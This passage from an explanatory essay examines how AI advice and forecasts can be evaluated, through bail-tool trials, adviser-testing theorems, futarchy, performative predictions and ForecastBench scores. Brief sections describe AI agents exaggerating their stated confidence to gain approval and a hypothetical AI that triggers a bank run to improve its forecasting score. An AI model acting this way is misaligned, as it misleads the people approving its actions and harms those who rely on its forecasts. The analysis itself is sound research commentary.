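The Dane County analysis treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it. But some of those people would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. Other defendants might commit a crime only because of the bail, for example after losing a job while in jail. Members of the same team address these cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a similar trial in Utah. They divide defendants into those who would commit no crime either way, those whom bail would stop, those whom bail would push into crime, and those who would commit a crime either way.

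Among 9,855 first arrests in Utah, judges released 18% of people without bail when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. Utah judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas Dane County judges were more lenient. Similar tools can therefore shift decisions in opposite directions, depending on which judges they advise and how a county turns scores into recommendations.

Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on the weights given to crime, to bail itself and to regret over bail that proves unnecessary. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Imai and colleagues leave the choice of weights to decision-makers.

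Their method also needs a stronger assumption than the one used in Dane County. It assumes that, once the analysis accounts for the recorded facts of a case, nothing else that influenced the judge's decision also predicts what the defendant would do. This is plausible in Utah because judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. The assumption would rarely hold for a decision like Ruth's choice of job, because much of what influences her, such as her impression of a future boss, is never written down.

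### From a tested model to an untested one

Chen and Oberst (2025) ask in *Just Trial Once* what an old trial can show about a new model, because new models appear faster than researchers can run trials. Their example is a system that alerts doctors when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. If the new model has a lower threshold, it will raise alerts for patients who never got one in the trial, and the trial data do not show how doctors would respond or how those patients would fare. Doctors may also distrust a system that raises too many false alerts and ignore even its correct ones. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in the same trial so that researchers observe a wider range of outputs.

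Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the possible results by using the correct answer for each past case, such as a diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. They make four main assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have in the same case.
- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much as those of a less accurate model, and its wrong ones do at least as much harm.
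- When a model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, people act as if there were no model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

In another invented example, the tested model raised no alert for 1,000 patients. A new model raises alerts for 200 of them, and half of those alerts are correct.

| Patients | Number | Recovered in the trial | Possible recoveries with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
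| No alert from the new model | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Correct new alert | 100 | 70 | 70 to 100 |
| False new alert | 100 | 90 | 0 to 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 830 to 950 |

Without the assumption about correct predictions, the range would be 760 to 960. The narrower range limits how much harm the new model could do, but it still includes the 920 recoveries in the trial. For alerts that no tested model raised, the range will always include the trial result, because the assumptions imply only that a correct alert does no harm, not that it helps.

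Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that used defendants and risk scores from Dane County but invented the judges' decisions and the outcomes. Each outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded court appearances and deducted a little for bail. In one test, the old model raised alerts for 28% of defendants and the new, retrained model for 46%. Chen and Oberst's method gave a range 0.36 wide for the new model's average outcome. The method Zhang and colleagues tested gave a range of 0.62 to 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. When the new model raised alerts for 80% of defendants, that range widened to 0.43 to 0.76.

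In the simulation, the researchers knew whether every defendant would have missed court if released. Real bail data lack this information for defendants who stay in jail, a problem called selective labels. In another test, the researchers removed the information for everyone who was not released without bail, and the range widened from 0.14 to 0.20 but still contained the true value. They also programmed the simulated judges to give more weight to alerts from more precise models, so the results do not show that real judges do this.

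Data from a trial of two or more models can disprove some of the assumptions. If patients did better when one model was wrong than when another was right about the same type of case, the first assumption is false. Passing this test does not prove the assumption, because the test compares averages and could miss harm to individuals. The third assumption looks doubtful in practice, since a doctor who trusts a model may be reassured when it gives no alert and send a sick patient home.

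This approach could be useful for tools like Penda's AI Consult, but only if researchers could sort their written comments into a few categories and establish the right answer for each patient. Career advice has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, so it is hard to see how anyone could apply the method to Ruth's choice.

### Showing or withholding advice at random

The bail trial's design is easier to apply to ordinary advice than its statistics are. Jailing people at random would have been indefensible, but the trial only randomized whether judges in Dane County received the AI recommendation. Judges kept full control of their decisions, and defendants in the control group got the hearing they would have had anyway. The developer of an AI adviser could similarly withhold its recommendation from a random half of willing users and compare how the two groups fare, while leaving everyone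 free to choose which job to take.

The method for counting hidden mistakes would be harder to apply to Ruth's choice. In the bail trial, the judge received the advice and the outcome was the defendant's behaviour, whereas Ruth would both receive the advice and experience the outcome. The AI's advice might change how happy she is at the hospital without changing her choice, for example by raising her expectations or suggesting how to negotiate her hours. A trial could still measure the total effect of the advice on her happiness, but researchers could not assume that the advice worked only through her decision.

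Randomly showing advice also reveals little about recommendations that people never follow. If an AI tells accountants to retrain as nurses and none of them do, those who see the advice will fare about the same as those who don't, whether the advice is good or bad. The trial's result, that showing the advice made no difference, would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to what would happen if a more persuasive model gave the same advice or if people came to trust AI enough to take it.

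## Judging policy advice when only one policy is tried

The developer of an AI careers adviser can withhold the AI's recommendation from a random half of users, but a government usually makes one choice for a whole country. If it cuts taxes when the opposition wanted to build railways instead, voters never learn what the railways would have achieved. The same is true if the rejected advice came from an AI. Babichenko developed the theorems on testing advisers mainly with governments and oppositions in mind.

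In each period of the model, a government and its adviser each name an option, and the public sees both choices but only the result of the government's. Both have partial information about the possible results, but one knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which one.

### One record, two explanations

Suppose each period brings a new project. Rejecting it always gives 2. Accepting it gives 3 if the project succeeds and 1 if it fails, so accepting is better whenever the chance of success is above 50%. Babichenko gives an example in which both sides honestly name the option that looks better to them, and the record is the same whichever side knows more.

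| How often | Government | Adviser | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the government knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the time | Rejects | Says reject | 0% | 40% |
| A third of the time | Rejects | Says accept | 80% | 40% |
| A third of the time | Accepts | Says accept | 80% | 80% |

The two sides disagree only in the middle row. If the adviser knows more, following the advice there would have given an average result of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 instead of 2. If the government knows more, following the advice would have given only 1.8. Either way, the public sees the government reject two projects in three and 80% of the accepted projects succeed. A longer record would only measure those rates more precisely.

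### A test that both sides want to win

The public can do better if the government and the adviser care only about winning than if they are honest. Babichenko studies scoring tests, which give each period a score based on the two sides' choices and the observed result. The government wins if its average score over time is positive, and the adviser wins if that average is negative. A rule fixed in advance settles ties.

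When the government and the adviser commit at the same moment, the test that works adds the result to the score if they named the same option. If they named different options, it subtracts the result when there are two options, or the result divided by n − 1 when there are n. The government therefore tries to match the adviser, and the adviser tries to avoid a match. The score changes more when the government picks an option with a good result, and the government wins ties.

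In an invented example, a tax cut is worth 4 and a railway programme 1 in half of all periods, and the values are the other way round in the rest. The adviser always knows which policy is better, and the government never does, so it picks at random. The adviser can then win by always naming the worse policy. Half the time the government picks the better one and the mismatch costs it 4. The other half it picks the worse one and the match earns it 1. Its average score is

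(−4 + 1) / 2 = −1.5,

and no other way of choosing would raise it. If instead the adviser knew nothing, the government could hold the average at zero by picking at random, and would win the tie.

Babichenko proves that this test identifies the better-informed side in the long run for any number of options, even if the decisions keep changing, provided that the extra information has some value in every period. But in the example, the adviser shows its knowledge by recommending the worse policy every time, so the public would learn from the advice whom to trust but should not follow it.

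### What the test costs the public

The government's choices suffer too. Suppose everyone knows that the tax cut is worth 9 and the railways 1. If the government always cuts taxes, the adviser will always name the railways, and the government will lose 9 points a period. To protect itself, the government has to cut taxes with a probability p that leaves the adviser nothing to gain from naming either policy:

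9p = 1 − p, so p = 0.1.

The public then gets 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 per period on average, when it could have had 9.

Other scoring tests do less damage, but with two options, no test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the achievable welfare. To prove this, Babichenko compares a safe policy worth, say, 100 with a risky one that yields either 1 or 1,000,000. When the chance of the million is 1%, the risky policy is worth about 10,000 on average, so the government has to choose it more than half the time to secure more than half of that. When the chance is zero, the government should always choose the safe policy. But in any test that identifies the better-informed side, the government's probability of choosing the risky policy changes only gradually as the chance of the million changes. The government will therefore still choose the risky policy about half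 the time when it is certain to yield only 1, and lose about half the welfare.

This limit applies to tests that score every period in the same way. A test could instead score only periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000, and reward the government for good results in all the others. Babichenko shows that such a test can identify the better-informed side with near certainty without making the public worse off in the long run. But a country that reforms its pensions once a decade would have too few periods for this to be practical.

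### When one side reacts to the other

Opposition parties usually hear the government's plan before they respond. When one side can react to the other, no scoring test works in general, even with only two options. But the order of moves matters in the special case where one option is safe, with a known result, and the other is risky.

The adviser can be tested if it makes its recommendation before the government decides. The government scores zero for rejecting a project. For accepting one, it scores the amount by which the adviser's recommendation turned out to be worse than the alternative. With the projects in the table, the government gains a point if it accepts a project that the adviser opposed and the project succeeds, or if it accepts one that the adviser supported and the project fails. It loses a point in the opposite cases, and the adviser wins ties. A better-informed government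 wins by accepting exactly the projects about which it knows the adviser is wrong. Unfortunately, this means accepting bad projects that the adviser recommended and rejecting good ones that it recommended, since accepting the good ones would lose the government a point.

If the government decides before the adviser makes a recommendation, no scoring test works, because the government can reject every project, and an adviser who knows that a rejected project would have succeeded cannot prove it. Anyone building a track record for an AI adviser should therefore at least record its recommendation before the human decides.

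### Asking for forecasts as well

These results are so negative partly because a bare recommendation contains very little information. Babichenko suggests also asking both sides to forecast the result of whatever the government does, with the adviser giving one forecast per option if it doesn't yet know the choice. The side with the smaller average squared error wins, and honest forecasting is the best way to win. In the table's example, a less informed adviser would give the accepted projects a 60% chance of success, while a better-informed one would say 80%. The record would show that 80% succeeded, so the forecasts would distinguish the two explanations that had looked identical.

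The public can still check the forecasts only against projects that the government accepted. In the example, a better-informed adviser is no better than the government at forecasting those, since both say 80%. The adviser's whole advantage lies in the projects that the government turned down. If the adviser and the government could take turns deciding, the public could compare their results.

Comparing two forecasters also avoids a problem with testing one alone, which is that a clever forecaster who knows nothing can pass. Babichenko traces this result to work by Alvaro Sandroni in 2003 and several later papers, which use an argument from game theory. The argument starts with any test that nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and treats nature as an opponent who picks those probabilities to make an ignorant forecaster fail. Whatever probabilities nature picks,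 a forecaster who stated them would nearly always pass. The minimax theorem then implies that one randomized way of forecasting nearly always passes whatever nature does, and an ignorant forecaster can use it. Researchers have avoided this result by relaxing what the test must do or by assuming more about how events arise. Tests that compare two forecasters typically reward each for forecasting as accurately as possible, but in Babichenko's tests of decisions, the better-informed side can win only by deciding badly some of the time.

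### Betting on each policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations choose between options by opening a conditional market on each. A trader might buy a contract that pays $1 if unemployment falls within two years of a government adopting a jobs plan, and would get the money back if the government didn't adopt it. A price of 80 cents therefore suggests an 80% chance that unemployment will fall if the government adopts the plan, and a second market gives the chance if it doesn't. In two of Hanson's examples recorded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, an aid agency could compare projects by how far traders expect each to reduce deaths, and shareholders could compare a company's expected share price with and without its chief executive. Hanson calls the use of such markets in government futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, and the government would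 adopt the policies that market prices suggest are most likely to deliver it.

The prices are conditional forecasts that estimate P(Y | a), the probability of outcome Y given that people observe the government taking action a. A government choosing a policy needs an interventional forecast, P(Y | do(a)), which is the probability of Y if someone imposes a regardless of the reasons for or against it, and this can differ widely from P(Y | a).

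Suppose a jobs plan succeeds 80% of the time in good economic conditions and 20% of the time in bad ones. Conditions are good half the time, officials can tell which they are, and they approve the plan only when conditions are good. Every approved plan then has an 80% chance, so P(Y | a) = 80%. Imposed at random, the plan would succeed

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 50%

of the time. Now suppose that unemployment would fall slightly more often without the plan, 85% of the time in good conditions and 25% in bad ones.

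| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Conditional forecast | Interventional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the plan | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Without the plan | 85% | 25% | 25% | 55% |

The plan does harm in all conditions, but the conditional forecasts make it look highly beneficial. The forecasts are accurate, since unemployment does fall after 80% of approvals and 25% of rejections. An AI could be perfectly calibrated on thousands of such forecasts and still recommend a harmful plan every time.

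### Dynomight's criticism and Hanson's reply

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets, like observational studies, can show a correlation without showing what caused it. For example, one market's prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. Dynomight thinks a no-fly zone probably would be dangerous, but declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might take other risks. Causation can also run in reverse. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, traders will associate the treaty with high emissions.

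Dynomight later described a game with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and a day before the markets close they learn which kind coin B is. The organizer then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Someone who has to pick a coin at the start should pick coin A, because it is more likely to land heads, but a bet on coin B is worth more. If coin B turns out to be always heads, its price rises, the organizer flips it and the bet pays. If it turns out to be always tails, its price collapses and the traders who bet on it get their money back.

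A user of the play-money betting site Manifold set up this game, and traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter objects that the game is artificial, because real policies don't come with known odds and people seldom learn their true nature just before the decision. It also reports a later contest in which traders used futarchy's conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one of the site's users. The traders won 4–3, about what guessing would achieve.

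Hanson had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. His reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that coin B's price is badly misleading but argues that the bias arises only if traders set the price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. To prevent this, he proposes that officials trade in the market or publish what they know, and that they announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If nobody knows when the best moment will be, a market can be held before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

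This would work for the jobs plan. If traders knew the conditions, the price in good times would be 80 cents with the plan and 85 cents without it, and in bad times 20 cents with it and 25 cents without it, so the plan would lose in both. But officials would have to reveal everything that influences them, which governments rarely do. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson uses a diagram to show that hidden information could make shareholders keep a chief executive they should dismiss, but he considers such reversals rare. His evidence is a set of similar diagrams with other correlations between the share value if the executive stays and the share value if the executive is dismissed. These diagrams cannot show which correlations are common in real decisions.

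Basing the decision directly on the market price doesn't completely remove the problem. Suppose an agency will go ahead with a project only if the market gives it at least a 25% chance of success. The price is 30%, but one trader thinks the true chance is 20% and considers betting against the project. If she is right, others will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25%, and the organizers will cancel her bet. If she is wrong, the bet will stand and she will lose money. She therefore has good reason not to bet, and when doubters don't bet, the price stays too high. Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short, announced period should reduce this effect, because traders then learn less from one another before the decision. How much bias would remain is an open question, which Hanson hopes to study in laboratory experiments.

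### Deciding at random some of the time

Both writers agree that randomization solves the problem. Dynomight suggests that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die after the market closes. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back, and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip picks the policy. Traders then make or lose money only when the policy is chosen independently of economic conditions, so prices would settle at 50 cents with the jobs plan and 55 cents without it.

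Adopting random policies is expensive, and Hanson suggests a cheaper version in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. A reader's comment under the post asks whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. The jobs plan shows that they would. Out of 1,000 proposals, officials would reject 500 because conditions were bad and 25 at random in good conditions. Unemployment would fall after

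(500 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.85) / 525 ≈ 28%

of all rejections, hardly different from the original 25%. If the bets counted only the 25 random rejections, the figure would be 85%, against 80% for the accepted plans, and traders could see that the plan does harm.

Randomization also deals with a forecaster who deliberately steers the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. The company rewards the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. An honest expert earns nothing, because the company then chooses wind, whose forecast the expert didn't change. By falsely claiming that wind has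 no chance, the expert can get the company to choose solar and earn a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

The solution is to give every option some chance and divide the reward by that chance. If π(a) is the probability that the company chooses option a, and s(a) is the expected reward for the forecast about a, the total expected reward is

Σ π(a) × s(a) / π(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them and does best by being honest about every option. The table gives the expected rewards if the company measures improvement by the Brier score. (Chen and colleagues use a version that doubles these figures.)

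| How the company decides and pays | Honest expert | Expert who claims wind cannot profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option with the better forecast | 0 | 0.11 |
| Picks it 95% of the time, pays the plain reward | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Picks it 95% of the time, divides the reward by the probability | 0.11 | −0.05 |

Chen and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind can make honesty the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company therefore sometimes has to act against its best information. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception, under certain technical conditions, in which several people report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. None of them can tell which option the combined reports will select, and this uncertainty removes the need for the company to choose at random.

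AI agents have a similar incentive if they must state their confidence before a person lets them act. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that are scored on the accuracy of their stated confidence but get the reward for a task only if that confidence wins approval. This gives them a reason to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule.

### What randomization costs

A track record takes longer to build when few decisions are randomized. An evaluator who needs 3,060 randomized cases to tell a 60% success rate from a 55% one, and who can randomize only 5% of decisions, needs 61,200 decisions in all. Forecasters can have an incentive to be honest long before then, because any forecast might count, but nobody will have checked yet whether their forecasts are accurate.

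*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* goes further and proposes deciding at random only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for.) Traders would have little reason to use a market that pays out so rarely, so a sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 on average to attract them would have to offer $10 million and would get it back 99.9% of the time. The post argues that an insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000. Readers reply that such large sums would earn more elsewhere, and that a rich trader could distort a price cheaply if the bets almost never counted.

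Some decisions are also too serious to make at random, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomize its no-fly zones. But some outcomes are nearly random without anyone randomizing them. Hanson has suggested markets on the effects of electing a candidate that count only if the vote is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random. However, a narrow result can itself cause problems, such as riots, that a clear win would have avoided, so these markets may mislead about ordinary victories.

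Chen and colleagues also describe a way to get good advice without randomness, by asking one expert for a recommendation and tying the expert's pay to the result. An expert who receives 1% of the energy company's profits will recommend whichever option looks more profitable. The company gets the best choice the expert can offer, but learns nothing reliable about the option it rejected. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites a 2020 proof by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that this limit is general. When reports determine the decision, a decision-maker can get an expert to truthfully reveal, at most, how good the recommended option is.

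### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome directly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 90% leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 10% leads to one. A forecast of exactly 50% is useless, but it gets the best possible Brier score, 0.25.

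Forecasts can also make themselves true. Suppose millions of savers ask the same AI about a bank. If it puts the chance of failure above 50%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Otherwise they stay, and it fails 5% of the time. Forecasts of 99% and 5% would both be correct, but their expected Brier scores are

0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010 and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048.

Lower scores are better, so an AI that optimized only for its score would cause the collapse by predicting it, and its track record would look excellent.

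Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. For the bank, the forecasts would be 99% if savers withdraw and 5% if they stay, whatever the AI announces. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the named response. It would fail if, for example, the forecast also frightened the bank's lenders. The problem of the solar and wind expert also returns, because a forecaster who can influence the response may skew the forecasts to get the response that is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the same point about conditional predictions in general. Boeken and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a reward that combines the decision-maker's own result with a suitably scaled accuracy score can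 keep the forecaster honest.

Career advice can fulfil itself in the same way. If an AI tells Ruth that she has a 90% chance of being content at the hospital, she may arrive more cheerful, make more friends and end up content partly because of the forecast. A long list of contented clients would not show whether the AI predicted well or just encouraged them. To find out, a researcher could record the AI's forecasts for a large group of people, show them to a random half, and check whether the forecasts came true as often for the people who never saw them.

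## ForecastBench and the record of AI on resolvable questions

A forecast of riots in the Philippines has almost no effect on whether they happen, so an evaluator can score it without hiding it from anyone. AI systems have a large public track record on questions like this. Much of it comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 questions that nobody can answer yet, and AI systems submit probabilities.

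Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* that the questions have to be new because an AI might remember the answers to old ones instead of predicting them. Earlier tests used questions that had already resolved, on the assumption that the AI's training data ended before the answers came out. But estimates of when the data ended can be wrong, and later training can add newer facts.

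Half of the questions come from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. In September 2025, one of them was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its recent monthly average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A data question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. Developers may enter systems that search the web or combine several models. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough of its questions have resolved to give a fairly stable score.

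To compare AI with people, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in past forecasting tournaments) and 500 members of the public. In July 2024 both groups forecast 200 of the questions. The average Brier score was 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecasts, 0.121 for the public's, and 0.122 for the best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25.

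### Adjusting for difficulty

Everyone in that comparison had the same questions. AI systems released since then have answered different questions, which may be easier or harder. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the adjustment the institute has used since October 2025 to compare the systems.

For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's own Brier score, based on its price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is

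forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score.

Suppose system A averages 0.06 on questions where the market averages 0.04, and system B averages 0.17 on questions where the market averages 0.20. Lower scores are better, so A has the better raw score. Subtracting the market's average gives adjusted scores of +0.02 for A and −0.03 for B, so B ranks higher after the adjustment.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, works out the superforecasters' real figures. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, they averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score was

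0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

Data questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them. It treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. These invented scores show how that can link people and systems that never answered the same question:

| | Questions from 2024 | Questions from 2026 |
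|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | none answered |
| Older AI | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| New AI | none answered | 0.14 |

The older AI scored 0.03 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 questions, so the method treats the 2026 questions as 0.03 harder. The new AI's score of 0.14 on the 2026 questions is then equivalent to 0.11 on the 2024 questions, which beats the superforecasters.

This depends on the older AI being equally good in both years. Its knowledge goes out of date, so it might do worse in 2026 even if the questions were no harder, which would make the new AI look better than it is. The institute limits this problem by leaving models out of the estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. The comparison with 2024 therefore has to go through a chain of models, and each link adds some error. The adjustment is still much better than none. In the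 institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

The leaderboard converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what a forecaster gets by always answering "50%". If C is the average difficulty of the market questions, the superforecasters' score on those questions is

100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + C)) = 100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6, with C = 0.0769.

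C changes as new questions resolve, so scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts.

The square root also rewards exaggeration on a single question, because the scale then measures the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. That incentive nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, since the square root applies only to the average. The institute's researchers first wrote in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) that the new scale was a proper scoring rule, but later withdrew the claim.

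### Likely parity in July 2026

When the institute introduced the adjustment, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI scored 0.101, where lower is better. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the gap at 0.017 and projected from the trend that AI would reach parity in November. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI, which also became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

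The p-values for the gap in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Luck could therefore explain any of these gaps. The systems and the superforecasters may still differ in accuracy, because a comparison with too few questions would also give high p-values.

Dominus's figures for market questions show how large a gap could go unnoticed. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' was −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. By a rough calculation from those intervals, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.0124. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, its true size would have to be

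2.80 × 0.0124 ≈ 0.035,

which is more than either side's whole advantage over the market. On market questions, then, parity means only that neither side is far ahead.

The institute stated most of these limits itself. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the extrapolation from them becomes less reliable over time. The results could shift as more questions resolve. Many of the intervals overlapped substantially, so the evidence favoured parity over an AI lead. The case for an AI lead was stronger on data questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. These questions largely involve looking up figures and working out how often something happens, tasks that suit AI.

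The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had not published any results by early December. The July comparison therefore still depends on forecasts people made two years earlier.

### A human baseline from 2024

A week after the parity announcement, Good Judgment published *Not So Fast*, which objects to comparing improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human performance. It says that the superforecasters in that snapshot worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas at Good Judgment they discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how the comparison turns out.

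The objection that the superforecasters worked alone is only half right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. But the complaint about updating is fair, and superforecasters today could also use much better AI tools than they had in 2024. Letting them update their forecasts and use these tools might well restore some of their lead.

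Good Judgment also doubts the institute's suggestion that market questions test judgment about unusual events. Two examples from the institute's list are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database and a climate record would help a great deal in answering these.

As a better test, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before rates were cut in September 2025, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s.

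One such success proves little. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%. A single cut isn't enough to establish whether the chance was that high, and the Federal Reserve schedules only eight of these decisions a year, so finding out would take a long time.

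### The score for copying the price

Market questions on ForecastBench include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can get a respectable score by copying that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the highest-ranked AI, came close to doing this. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

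Dominus calculated what a pure copier would earn. A forecaster who somehow submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. The older price is less accurate, by 0.0076 on average, so a forecaster who copies it gets

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.9.

The table compares this with other scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
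| Always answers "50%" | 50 |
| The institute's own AI baselines, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same baselines, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price supplied with the question | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baselines gained about 16 points from seeing the price but would have done better still if they had repeated it unchanged. Cassi's score is equivalent to a Brier score of 0.055, and the copier's to 0.085. Copying alone therefore achieves about 85% of Cassi's improvement over always answering "50%":

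(0.25 − 0.085) / (0.25 − 0.055) ≈ 0.85.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, did better or worse than the market. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would appear significantly better by chance (527 × 0.025 ≈ 13). After a standard correction for this, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

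The test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus says the benchmark was the price forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, ten days later. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

The correction would also have kept a single strong system among 526 ordinary ones from passing, however good it was. That system would have needed a p-value of about 0.05/527, or 0.0001, but Dominus estimated p-values from 2,000 random resamples, which cannot produce one below 0.0005.

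Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as a yardstick, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention because it had outperformed so many other systems, probably on many of the same questions. There is reasonable evidence that the superforecasters beat the market and somewhat weaker evidence that Cassi did.

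Forecasters can legitimately use market prices. The superforecasters saw them too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". An earlier version of Cassi's system compared its forecast with the price and reconsidered if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Prices are also useful to anyone who wants to know who will win an election. But no market offers a price on Ruth's contentment at the hospital, so the part of a score that comes from copying prices is no evidence of the quality of the advice she would get. The 51.5 in the table is more relevant to her, although it comes from plain models without web search and understates what the best systems can do.

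Trading profits are another way to test whether an AI can beat market prices. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the founder of one forecasting company used an AI to turn $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. A trader can choose to bet only when it disagrees with the price, whereas ForecastBench entrants must answer every question, including the half of market questions where the price is already within five points of 0 or 100%. The profits are good evidence that this AI found many mistaken prices. The founder said he could not repeat this because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

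### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

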